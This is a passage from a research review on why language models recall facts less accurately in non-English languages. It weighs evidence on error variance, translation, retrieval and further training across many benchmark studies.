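target language, biased error: softmax(α_t × z′), where z′ has a different top answer

Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 90% of the time in the source language. If α_t is half of α_s, this drops to 75% in the target language. Asking 11 times and taking the most common answer raises accuracy to 97%, because the right answer is still more likely than the wrong one. If a biased error instead makes the wrong answer 75% likely, the same vote lowers accuracy from 25% to 3%. Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore show which kind of error a model makes.

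One of their examples is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, gave the correct year, 1992, when asked in Hindi. In other languages its answers varied widely but centred near the correct year. If the model had not recognised the name, its guesses should have been much further off.

### Averaging out the variation

Piratla and colleagues tested four closed models and one open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1. Most of their questions came from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. They asked each question ten times per language and combined the answers (an ensemble). The more answers they combined, the closer the results in the source and target languages became. They estimate that errors are unbiased for about 90% of these questions, and for about 95% in a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question.

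These percentages overstate the case because they are shares of all questions, not just those the model gets wrong in the target language. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 10.9 points less accurate in the target languages than in the source language, so biased errors on 10% of the questions could alone explain most of that gap. The estimate for the Wikipedia questions also averages answers over all target languages, so different mistakes in different languages could partly cancel out.

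Questions whose answer is a year are better evidence, because a program can check the answers exactly. After Piratla and colleagues combined ten answers, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested on these questions.

A second kind of ensemble instead varies the question by including up to five translations alongside the original in one prompt, and the model answers once. The transfer score in the table is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source and target languages. The gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points.

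| Model | Transfer score, question alone | Transfer score, five translations | Gap, question alone | Gap, five translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 40.2 | 45.3 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 29.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 50.9 | 54.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, 12 points. Part of that gain came from better answers in the source language, so its gap shrank by only about five points. The translations may also have helped because one of them could be in a language the model understands better, which is unrelated to variance. For DeepSeek-R1, an English translation alone worked just as well.

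Adding translations helped less reliably in lower-resource languages. Piratla and colleagues treated English and Chinese as high-resource, and Hebrew and Indonesian as low-resource. When a fact came from a high-resource language and the question was in a low-resource one, adding five translations helped all six models in this comparison. When both languages were low-resource, all four closed models did worse with the translations, and GPT-5's transfer score fell from 46.6 to 31.0. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B improved by a few points, but both started at only 8.5. Hebrew and Indonesian have far more text online than Swahili or Javanese. Piratla and colleagues say their explanation does not extend to languages a model has never seen, and they do not know why answers vary more in the target language.

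### Evidence from mixture-of-experts models

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) looks for the parts of a model needed to recall a particular fact. The researchers used two open-weight models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 30B, each with about 6,000 experts (sub-networks). They asked 783 short questions in 12 to 42 languages each and compared the experts active for right answers with those active for wrong ones.

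They then switched off the experts they had linked to a question, usually about 20, and asked the question again. GLM lost 48.0% of its correct answers and Qwen3 lost 35.5%. When they switched off experts linked to a different question, each model lost only about 7%. GLM could no longer answer 18% of the questions correctly in any language. These facts therefore seem to depend on components that several languages share, as both explanations assume.

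Forcing the model to use these experts more often did not help in the languages where it had failed. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers that is missing in those languages, which fits the idea that the model fails at an earlier step.

The results on variance are mixed. Answers changed more from run to run in lower-resource languages, as Piratla and colleagues would expect, but overall variation between runs was only 1% to 2%. Even so, for 62% of the questions, GLM answered correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. Qwen3 did so for 54%.

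The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them choose the most likely token almost every time. In the earlier two-answer example, this setting would raise the probability of the right answer from 75% to more than 99.99%. If the errors were unbiased, a low temperature should have removed most of the inconsistency. Piratla and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a low temperature can itself introduce bias. At a temperature of zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave 1986 as the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, while at the default setting its answers averaged 1991.7, a difference their mathematical model doesn't explain.

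Rewording a question in English also produced inconsistent answers. When 250 questions were each asked in 11 English versions, Qwen3 answered 125 of them correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others, almost as many as when they were asked in 31 languages (139). GLM was inconsistent on 76 questions across the English versions and 158 across the languages. Recall of obscure facts therefore depends on wording even within English, and a new language may partly act like an unfamiliar wording. But GLM answered 70 questions correctly in every English version and Qwen3 answered 37, while neither model answered any of them correctly in all 31 languages.

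### Where the two explanations disagree

The explanations are partly compatible. If a model only weakly activates the mechanism it uses to recall facts in English, the right answer may get a smaller lead over the others, and the model's answers will vary more. But the explanations lead to different predictions when the path through English fails completely. If LLaMA2 converts "Ottawa" into "Toronto" every time, asking again will not help, but changing the activations might. If the model only favours "Ottawa" less strongly in Chinese, taking the most common of several answers should be enough.

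The results for LLaMA-3.2 3B fit biased errors better. If errors were unbiased, the model's top-ranked answer should be the same in every language, but Lu and colleagues found that this answer was correct 61% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese. The much larger models that Piratla and colleagues tested may fail in this way less often, which would make variance responsible for a larger share of their remaining errors. The studies also used different facts, since many of the questions about single-language Wikipedia articles were based on articles in languages other than English.

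Names are a likely source of these errors. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models recalled facts more consistently between two languages when they could match the names in both, and that supplying the English name improved recall. In two closed Gemini 2.0 models, Piratla and colleagues removed 60% to 70% of the gap between languages by writing the names as in the source language and keeping the rest of the question in the target language. This suggests that many errors begin when a model reads the question, before it has an answer to put into the target language.

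### Consequences for long texts

Neither explanation has been tested on biographies, where a model has to recall and express dozens of facts. A small loss of confidence on each fact adds up. A model that gets each of ten independent facts right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, but at 75% per fact, the chance is 6%.

Unbiased errors would change across several drafts of the same biography, so a claim that recurred would probably be true. Biased errors would recur along with the true claims, so comparing drafts would make these errors look more reliable. Chataigner and colleagues' collection would allow a rough test of this difference, because it contains up to three biographies of each person from the same model in the same language.

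A wrong fact can also affect what the model writes next, since its own earlier text becomes part of the input. This effect was weak in English biographies by GPT-4o, a closed model. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts and almost none between facts further apart. When the researchers put false details, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence, the remaining sentences were 91.2% precise, compared with 90.8% without the change. Errors late in a text seemed to occur mainly because the model had already stated the facts it knew well.

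However, getting a person's birth date wrong has little effect on the other facts in a text. If a model misreads a name in Korean and starts writing about someone else, most of the later facts will be wrong too. Misreading names could therefore make whole texts wrong, while unbiased errors would mostly be scattered through a text.

Earlier errors matter more in other kinds of long output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) evaluates more than 50 models on generated tasks with exact answers, such as multiplying matrices. Corrupting earlier parts of an answer made later parts less accurate, and the total error in the preceding answer mattered more than nearby errors. Facts in a biography may depend on each other less than the parts of these tasks.

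Amit and colleagues also found that the probabilities a model gives to its own words often did not separate correct from incorrect items within a long answer. So even if low confidence causes many errors in other languages, it may be hard to use the model's confidence to find the wrong facts in a biography.

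## Do asking in English, translating or supplying reference text reduce errors?

All three can reduce errors, but none reliably brings a low-resource language up to the level of English. Asking in English made low-resource biographies about nine points more precise. In short-answer tests, translating the question into English and the answer back raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points, mostly in closed models. Supplying reference text brought larger gains in one test, but a search program has to find the right passage and the model has to use it properly, and both steps tend to work worse in low-resource languages.

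### Asking in English

When Chataigner and colleagues wrote their requests in English and specified the language of the answer, precision rose from 47.6% to 56.9% in the low-resource group but by less than one percentage point in the high-resource group. This adds no running cost, but the user has to know some English, and four of the six models gave more unusable answers.

Users who read English can also take the answer in English. In *Better To Ask in English?*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) compared asking in English with asking in 19 Indian languages. They used 200 short questions per language, mostly about India's history, geography, politics, literature and economy. A judge model, LLaMA-3.1 405B, compared each answer with a reference answer and rated its factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The table shows seven of the 20 languages.

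| Model | English | Hindi | Marathi | Nepali | Tamil | Bengali | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.42 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 2.69 | 2.12 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 3.35 | 3.28 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.11 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.30 | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 4.24 | 4.32 | 4.11 | – | – | – | – |

The three open-weight models in the table scored higher in English than in any Indian language, although the questions were mostly about India. The benefit of switching to English ranged from almost nothing for Gemma-2 9B in Nepali to nearly two points for LLaMA in Sindhi. GPT-4o scored slightly higher in Hindi than in English, so English did not score higher in every comparison, as Rohera and colleagues conclude. GPT-4o still made errors in Marathi that it avoided in English. It correctly named Balshastri Jambhekar when asked in English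 who edited the first Marathi newspaper, *Darpan*. In Marathi, it named someone else and dated the paper to 1941, more than a century too late.

The scores for individual languages are less certain. The Odia and Urdu scores are identical for every model and every measure, which is probably a copying error. The seven Indian languages with the best results all use Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They include Dogri and Sanskrit, which have much less text online than Bengali. Facts may carry over more easily from Hindi to languages that share tokens with it, but a judge model that works better on Devanagari than on other scripts could produce the same pattern, and no human checked the ratings.

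*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. LLaMA and Mistral mostly did too, with Arabic as the exception. The paper attributes the advantage of English in earlier studies to questions about general knowledge, which is better documented in English. This is consistent with the exam results, where English helped less on questions about facts from local sources.

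The benefit of English prompts also depends on the model. In a multiple-choice reading test, *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found large gains from English prompts for Qwen in medium- and low-resource languages, but almost none for LLaMA. Always prompting in English would therefore improve results for some models and subjects and worsen them for others.

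### Translating the question and the answer

If the user needs the answer in Bengali, the system can translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. A single prompt can include instructions for all three steps.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with five closed models and one open-weight model, Qwen3 235B. They used two sets of short questions. CLIKE covers facts that also appear in the Wikipedia of the question's language, while ECLeKTic covers subjects that have an article in only one of its 12 languages. Compared with answering directly, going through English raised accuracy by 12 points on CLIKE and 9 on ECLeKTic, while reasoning in the question's own language raised it by 7 and 6. The best single-answer method had the model first consider where the fact came from and then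 choose a language to reason in, which raised accuracy by 16 and 15 points.

The table shows CLIKE accuracy for some of the languages.

| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in that language | Through English | Through a language the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| Russian | 50.2% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
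| Hebrew | 49.4% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Bengali | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

The effect is clearest in Bengali. Reasoning in Bengali made no difference, but going through English added 17 points, so the models could often recall the fact in English when they could not in Bengali. English questions scored the same with and without this step, as expected when there is nothing to translate. Some languages ended up scoring above English, which is possible because the set of facts differed between languages.

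Letting the model choose the language worked slightly better on ECLeKTic (53.1%) than telling it which language the fact came from (51.0%). On CLIKE, a single answer through a chosen language was correct 70.4% of the time, while 13 attempts in the question's own language gave at most 64.0%. Adding a second switch, to English, within the same response did not help, because the model kept its answer from the first switch in 99% of cases.

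A closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers. Diskind and colleagues found no mistakes in the 100 judgements they checked by hand. Bengali is the lowest-resource language in CLIKE, so the results may not hold for Swahili or Javanese.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, tend to write those steps in English or Chinese without being told to, then reply in the user's language (*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, 2025). Telling these models to think in English may therefore add little.

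### Errors that translation adds

Each translation step can introduce errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reasoned better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating the question sometimes caused errors they would probably have avoided otherwise. For example, a model that misreads a name while translating may then give a correct answer about the wrong person.

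Translation can help even when its quality is poor. *No One Fits All* (2026) compared answering directly with answering after translation in two multiple-choice tests, and the advantage of translation shrank as translation quality improved. This is probably because the low-quality translations were mostly from low-resource languages, in which the models did even worse when answering directly.

Multiple-choice tests make this remedy look better than it would be for a biography, because the model only picks an option and doesn't have to translate its answer back. Translating back is a serious obstacle in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through sequences of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, scored about 90 for quality on sequences of high- and medium-resource languages and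 75.4 on African and South American ones. Qwen3.5 397B, the next-best model on the latter, scored only 43.7. Mistakes add up over a sequence, so a single translation would lose less. But a small open-weight model that recalled every fact correctly in English could still garble many of them when translating a biography into Yoruba.

It may also be better to translate only part of a prompt. *Beyond English* (2025) found a partial translation that beat translating the whole prompt in 92% of the languages tested, and one that beat leaving the prompt in its original language in 90%. The gains were largest in low-resource languages. But the tasks included finding names in a text, which doesn't require the model to recall facts. The best parts to translate also varied with the task and the language.

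### Translating claims for a fact-checker

Translation can also help models check claims. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, translate Greek and Romanian claims into English. The table shows the two fact-checking models' accuracy with undamaged evidence.

| Model | English | Greek | Greek, translated | Romanian | Romanian, translated |
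|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 80.0% | 24.7% | 64.2% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% |

Translation closed 71% of LLaMA's gap between Greek and English and 53% of its gap between Romanian and English. For Qwen, it closed only about 35% of each gap. The claims differed between languages, so some of the remaining gap may come from harder claims rather than lost meaning.

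These gains are weak evidence that translation made the models better at telling true claims from false ones. None of the claims was true, and most were labelled "Refuted", the only verdict that counted as correct. A model that called every claim false would have scored almost perfectly. LLaMA may simply have been more likely to reject claims when they were in English.

### How retrieval works

Translation only helps if the model knows the fact in some language. Retrieval instead supplies the fact as text:

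1. A program divides a reference collection, such as a Wikipedia, into short passages.
2. A search program, the retriever, ranks the passages by how well they match the question.
3. The system adds the best passages to the prompt, often between two and five.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with an instruction to rely on the passages.

Retrievers come in two main kinds. A lexical retriever such as BM25 matches a question to passages that share its words, so it rarely matches a Swahili question with an English passage. An embedding retriever converts the question and the passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so in principle it can match them across languages.

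In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a training method with retrieval. They asked 500 questions about Singaporean culture in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For retrieval, they added the two best passages to the prompt. Language experts accepted an answer only if it was complete and had no factual errors. The table shows the share of accepted answers.

| Model | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
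|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Gemma 7B with retrieval | 53% | 50% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B with retrieval | 58% | 52% | 31% |

The improvement in Chinese and Malay was between 34 and 54 points, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as modest. In Tamil it was 29 points, but about 70% of the answers still failed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble understanding and using the passages in low-resource languages. The retriever could also have found worse passages for the Tamil questions, and the results do not separate the two causes. Some answers failed because they were incomplete, so the table understates how many were free of factual errors.

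### When the collection is thin

If a language's Wikipedia doesn't contain a fact, no retriever can find it there. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence 316 Wikipedias offer. A program looked for facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, on the page about each fact's subject. Five languages supplied 63.4% of the evidence, while the 200 smallest together supplied 2.7%.

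Even when a Wikipedia page on the subject existed, the program found evidence for only 36% of facts in low-resource languages, compared with 79% in high-resource ones. The true difference is probably smaller, because human checks suggest that the program missed about 36% of the existing evidence in the lowest-resource group and 17% in the highest. This was partly because it did not recognise how smaller Wikipedias format their information boxes.

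Shen and colleagues then tested whether retrieval worked better with FactNet, which stores single sentences, table cells and infobox entries that are each linked to a fact, than with ordinary Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens. They used the same retriever for both. The table shows how well the system found evidence for the claims in FEVER, a fact-checking test. The F1 score combines the share of returned evidence that is relevant with the share of relevant evidence that was found.

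| Claims | Wikipedia passages | FactNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FEVER test, in English | 72.3 | 76.8 |
| Medium-resource languages | 54.2 | 61.7 |
| Low-resource languages | 38.1 | 47.3 |

FactNet helped most in low-resource languages, but the gap with English shrank only from 34 to about 30 points. On TriviaQA, a set of English questions, FactNet raised the share of exactly correct answers from 67.8% to 71.2%. Of the errors that remained with FactNet, 27% were about rare subjects for which it contained no evidence, and 31% were about facts that had changed over time.

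Both versions used retrieval, so the results show the value of a better collection rather than of retrieval itself. The model that read the passages was small and trained for that task. A general chat model such as LLaMA or Qwen might make better use of ordinary passages.

### When the retriever is weak

When the collection of documents in one language is small, a system could search a larger one in another language. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current retrievers can do this. Its benchmark has more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The health claims come from documents that people translated into every language, while the culture and news claims come from separate documents in each language.

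The table shows nDCG@10, which is 1 if the most relevant documents fill the first ten places and 0 if none of the first ten is relevant. AfriE5 is a version of the E5 retriever for African languages.

| Retriever | Health, English | Health, African average | Culture and news, English | Culture and news, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 | 0.229 | 0.113 | 0.735 | 0.532 |
| AfriE5 | 0.298 | 0.222 | 0.752 | 0.490 |
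| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.426 | 0.394 |

The health scores are low because the retrievers had to find the relevant documents in all 11 languages. When only documents in the claim's language counted, the scores were two to three times as high. The retrievers could therefore often find a Yoruba document for a Yoruba claim but were much worse at finding the same document in English. This makes it harder to make up for a small Wikipedia by searching a large one.

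The 8B Qwen3 retriever was not much better than the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, which had an African average of 0.091 on health and 0.370 on culture and news. AfriE5 nearly doubled the health score, so suitable training seems to matter more than size. At picking out the relevant sentences within a document about culture or news, BM25 was slightly better on average than every embedding retriever, perhaps because local names are easier to match by spelling than by meaning.

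Translation can help when the documents and the question are in different languages, but only if it covers enough of the prompt. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* found that translating only the question into English left the evidence in another language, and the model had more trouble using it. Translating more of the prompt reduced these failures but sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones, especially in low-resource languages.

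Azime and colleagues also had language models classify documents as supporting a claim, refuting it or doing neither. Marking the relevant sentences made little consistent difference, which they take as a sign that models rely on knowledge from training rather than on the evidence. But the models received the whole document in both cases, so the test only shows that marking the relevant sentences didn't help much.

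Three worked examples in the prompt helped more. They raised the accuracy of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model for African languages, from 34% (about chance) to 77%. Part of this gain may come from the model learning how to use the three labels, which would not help it write a biography.

### Errors that remain when the passages are good

Even with the right passage in the prompt, a model can misread it or add something that isn't there. In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) examined this in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. For each language, they took 250 questions written by native speakers and gave each one five Wikipedia passages in the same language, at least one of them relevant. The answers came from LLaMA-3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and two closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Native speakers then judged whether the passages supported each sentence of the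 answers.

| Language | Unsupported sentences | Added information | Contradicted the passages | Drew a wrong conclusion | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 30 |
| German | 26.7% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 0.6% | 27 |
| Spanish | 32.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 52 |
| French | about 38% | 15.0% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 49 |
| Hindi | 25.6% | 14.8% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 24 |

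Depending on the language, between a quarter and nearly two fifths of the sentences had no support in the passages. Hindi had the lowest share, six percentage points below English, although it has by far the least web text of the five languages. With about 400 sentences per language, this difference could be due to chance. The questions also differed between languages, and some may have been easier. In Hindi, 41% of all sentences closely paraphrased a passage, compared with 9% in English, where the models more often had to draw a conclusion from the text.

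The types of error varied more than the totals. Hindi answers added unsupported information about twice as often as English ones, while wrong conclusions were common only in English. These differences are less reliable than the totals because annotators agreed well on whether a sentence had support but much less on the type of error. The figures also combine open-weight and closed models. An unsupported sentence may still be true.

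The gap was much larger in the test by Thoresen and Smart, who supplied a passage that contained the answer word for word. Their detector marked 1% of Qwen3 14B's tokens as unsupported in English, 3% in German, 8% in Danish and 17% in Icelandic. The 70B Cogito model had the lowest rate in Icelandic, at 15%. If the detector is right, supplying the correct passage is far less effective in Icelandic than in English.

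The detector was about 90% accurate in Danish and German, but its accuracy in Icelandic is unknown. Tokenization could also raise the share of marked tokens if wrong words were split into more pieces than correct ones, as could happen with unfamiliar names. Splitting every word into more pieces would not change the share, because the total number of tokens would grow as well.

For the 32B Cogito model in Icelandic, the detector marked 18% of all tokens, and 18% of answers had at least one marked token. Unless those answers were unusually long, the detector must have marked nearly every token in them. Either the model got these answers completely wrong or the detector misjudged them as a whole.

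MEMERAG and the Icelandic test may disagree because of the languages rather than the methods. The models' training data probably contained much more Hindi than Icelandic. A human check of the Icelandic answers would show how much of the gap is real.

Passages in another language can also make the model stop writing in the language the user asked for. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examined this problem in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The problem matters most for low-resource languages, where systems are most likely to need foreign sources and models already answer in the wrong language more often.

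### Tests on long texts

Most of these results come from short answers, multiple-choice questions or claims, and even the MEMERAG answers averaged no more than 52 words. An exception is Chataigner and colleagues' test of English prompts, in which the models wrote whole biographies. Search may also help with long texts in English, since PerplexityAI's biographies were more precise than ChatGPT's. However, the two systems may have differed in other ways.

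Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, gave three open-weight models a short English Wikipedia biography of a woman and a longer article about her in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani, and asked them to add the missing information to the English text. They used 100 women per language. The non-English articles contained about 89 claims on average, compared with 31 in the English ones. They chose the pairs for this difference, so it isn't typical of Wikipedia, but it shows that English isn't always the best source for people who are better known elsewhere.

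The writing model received the second article in one of three forms: the original language, an English translation, or a list of English claims. To make the list, GPT-5.1, a closed model, extracted claims from both articles. A search program found the most similar English claims for each foreign one, and Qwen3.5 9B compared them. The writing model received only the claims that added new information.

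Giving the models translations or claim lists led them to add more supported information than giving them the original article did, but only the claim lists greatly reduced hallucination. The lists probably worked better because the facts were chosen in advance, so the models didn't have to compare two long articles while writing. Making the lists takes several extra steps, including one comparison for every pair of similar claims, and one article alone had more than 1,300 claims.

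Song and colleagues had their models write in English, the language the models handle best. A system that wrote Swahili biographies from English sources could use the same kind of claim list, but it would have to express every claim in Swahili. Native speakers would need to check the text against the list to count how many facts had changed.

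## Can further training close the gap or teach a model to withhold doubtful claims?

Further training often makes models more accurate in languages other than English, usually with little or no loss in English. But the gap between languages tends to shrink only slightly, because accuracy also rises in the stronger languages. Programs that detect likely errors still work fairly well in some lower-resource languages, so a model could use them to leave out doubtful claims. This would make its texts more precise but shorter, which matters more in languages where it already writes little. These experiments all used short answers or multiple-choice questions, not biographies.

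### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining means continuing to train an existing model to predict the next token, usually on text in the target language. When Oji and colleagues trained their small English model on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, its accuracy in Persian rose by about 21 points, while its accuracy in English fell from 55.2% to 52.6%, a difference of 13 facts out of 500. About 12% of the training text was English and code, a precaution called replay, which probably helped the model retain what it had learned.

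Most of the gain in Persian came from text that mentioned the people and places in the test. Continued pretraining therefore works best when the new text contains the relevant facts, and low-resource languages have the least text available.

Further training can also make a model lose facts about the region it is being adapted to. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) compared LLaMA-3 8B with a version that AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. Of 1,293 questions about Swedish public figures and sports events, asked in Swedish, the original answered 257 correctly and the adapted model 299. The adapted model correctly answered 134 questions that the original had missed, many of them about people little known abroad. But it missed 92 that the original had answered correctly, including one about where the Gothenburg half marathon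 starts.

Some of these losses may come from a later training stage, because AI Sweden had also taught its model to follow instructions in Swedish only. The model therefore replied in Swedish even to English questions. Its English score dropped from 21.2% to 13.0%, but the scoring program looked for English words and rejected correct Swedish answers, so the true loss in English is unknown. The program also accepted correct answers that included false claims, such as one from the original LLaMA that correctly called Sven-Göran Eriksson a football coach and then listed teams he had never managed.

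Training on a small amount of translated text can do more harm than good. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two 7B models on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text in 12 languages, mostly from TED talks. That is less than 1% of the amount used in the Persian experiment. When the models had to write the answers themselves, accuracy fell from 24.6% to 17.1% for the mainly English OLMo-2 and from 47.7% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5. Von Rad and colleagues describe the effect on OLMo-2 as mildly positive, but only because its multiple-choice answers became slightly more consistent across languages.

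### Training a model to represent translations alike

Zheng and colleagues added a second objective to continued pretraining. It rewards the model for representing a sentence and its translation with similar lists of numbers, and for keeping unrelated sentences apart. For sentence i in one language, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(i, translation of i)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, j)/τ)]

The sum covers every sentence j from the other language in the same batch, sim measures similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss penalizes non-matching sentences with high similarity. Training started with sentence pairs and continued with paragraphs.

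The next step was fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example questions and answers, including 10,000 English examples about Singaporean culture. The models also learned to reason and answer in English, then give the answer in the user's language. The table shows the share of answers that language experts accepted as complete and error-free.

| Model and training | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
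|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Gemma 7B, answering through English | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Gemma 7B, both methods | 71% | 66% | 60% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, answering through English | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, both methods | 74% | 63% | 55% |

Tamil improved almost as much as Chinese, and its final results were nearly twice as good as those with retrieval. For both models, more than half of the improvement in every language came from answering through English, which other systems can do with a prompt alone.

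The starting point was unusually weak, however. LLaMA-3.1 can write Chinese reasonably well, so a rate of 4% suggests that fine-tuning on English examples had damaged its Chinese answers. Part of the gain may only come from repairing that damage. The models had also just learned about this subject in English, and facts from ordinary pretraining may be harder to carry over to other languages. The comparison covers only the three target languages, so it doesn't show whether English answers got worse.

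### Fine-tuning on mixed-language text

A simpler method is to train a model on text that keeps switching languages. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) split English Wikipedia articles into pieces ranging from a few words to whole documents. They then used Google Translate to put each piece into a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Each piece appeared in only one language, so the models never saw a text next to its translation.

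To test the effect, Chua and colleagues used general-knowledge questions with four options, either entirely in English or with the question and each option in different languages. These are the results for text mixed at the level of words:

| Model | English, before | English, after | Mixed languages, before | Mixed languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 41.5% | 42.0% | 32.2% | 34.1% |
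| LLaMA-3 8B | 60.5% | 60.3% | 48.6% | 50.9% |

The gap for LLaMA-3 shrank from 11.9 to 9.4 points, and English accuracy hardly changed. Training on the original English articles did not help. But few people ask questions in five languages at once, and the models may simply have adapted to mixed-language text.

A quiz about Harry Potter, with each question in a single language, is closer to normal use. Accuracy on it rose in the five training languages and in 11 others, including Malay, Bengali and Amharic. A keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in the training text, so the models probably made better use of what they already knew. Scores rose in English too, so some of the improvement did not come from transferring knowledge between languages.

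### Training for consistent and correct answers

Instead of adding text, developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method called direct consistency optimization (DCO). It combines the probabilities that the original model gives to an answer in two languages. For Swahili and English, the target is

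new probability in Swahili ∝ p(answer in Swahili) × p(answer in English)^β

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 40% in Swahili and 90% in English. With β = 1, the right answer gets 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and the wrong one 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the new Swahili probability of the right answer is 0.36/0.42, or 86%. The same calculation lowers the English probability from 90% to 86%. Setting β to 2 for Swahili and 0.5 for English gives 98% in Swahili and reduces the drop in English, to 88%.

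The method does not identify which language has the right answer. If the model assigns a 90% probability to a wrong answer in English and 60% to the right one in Swahili, training with β = 1 lowers the right answer's probability in Swahili to 14%. This is a particular risk for local facts that English sources rarely cover.

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on exam questions that people had translated from English into 14 languages. The training in this table used no correct answers.

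| Model | English, before | English, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.5% | 76.5% | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.6% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.1% | 71.0% | 62.3% | 64.8% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 59.8% | 60.3% | 52.9% | 53.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 57.3% | 64.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |

No model got worse in English. The gap shrank from 14.4 to 8.8 points for Qwen2.5 but stayed almost the same for Aya-Expanse and LLaMA. LLaMA gained 7.5 points in English without being trained on any correct answers, so it may mainly have learned the test format.

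Liu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. With human-annotated answers, DPO raised LLaMA's accuracy by 8.0 points in English and 8.8 in the other languages, only slightly more than DCO.

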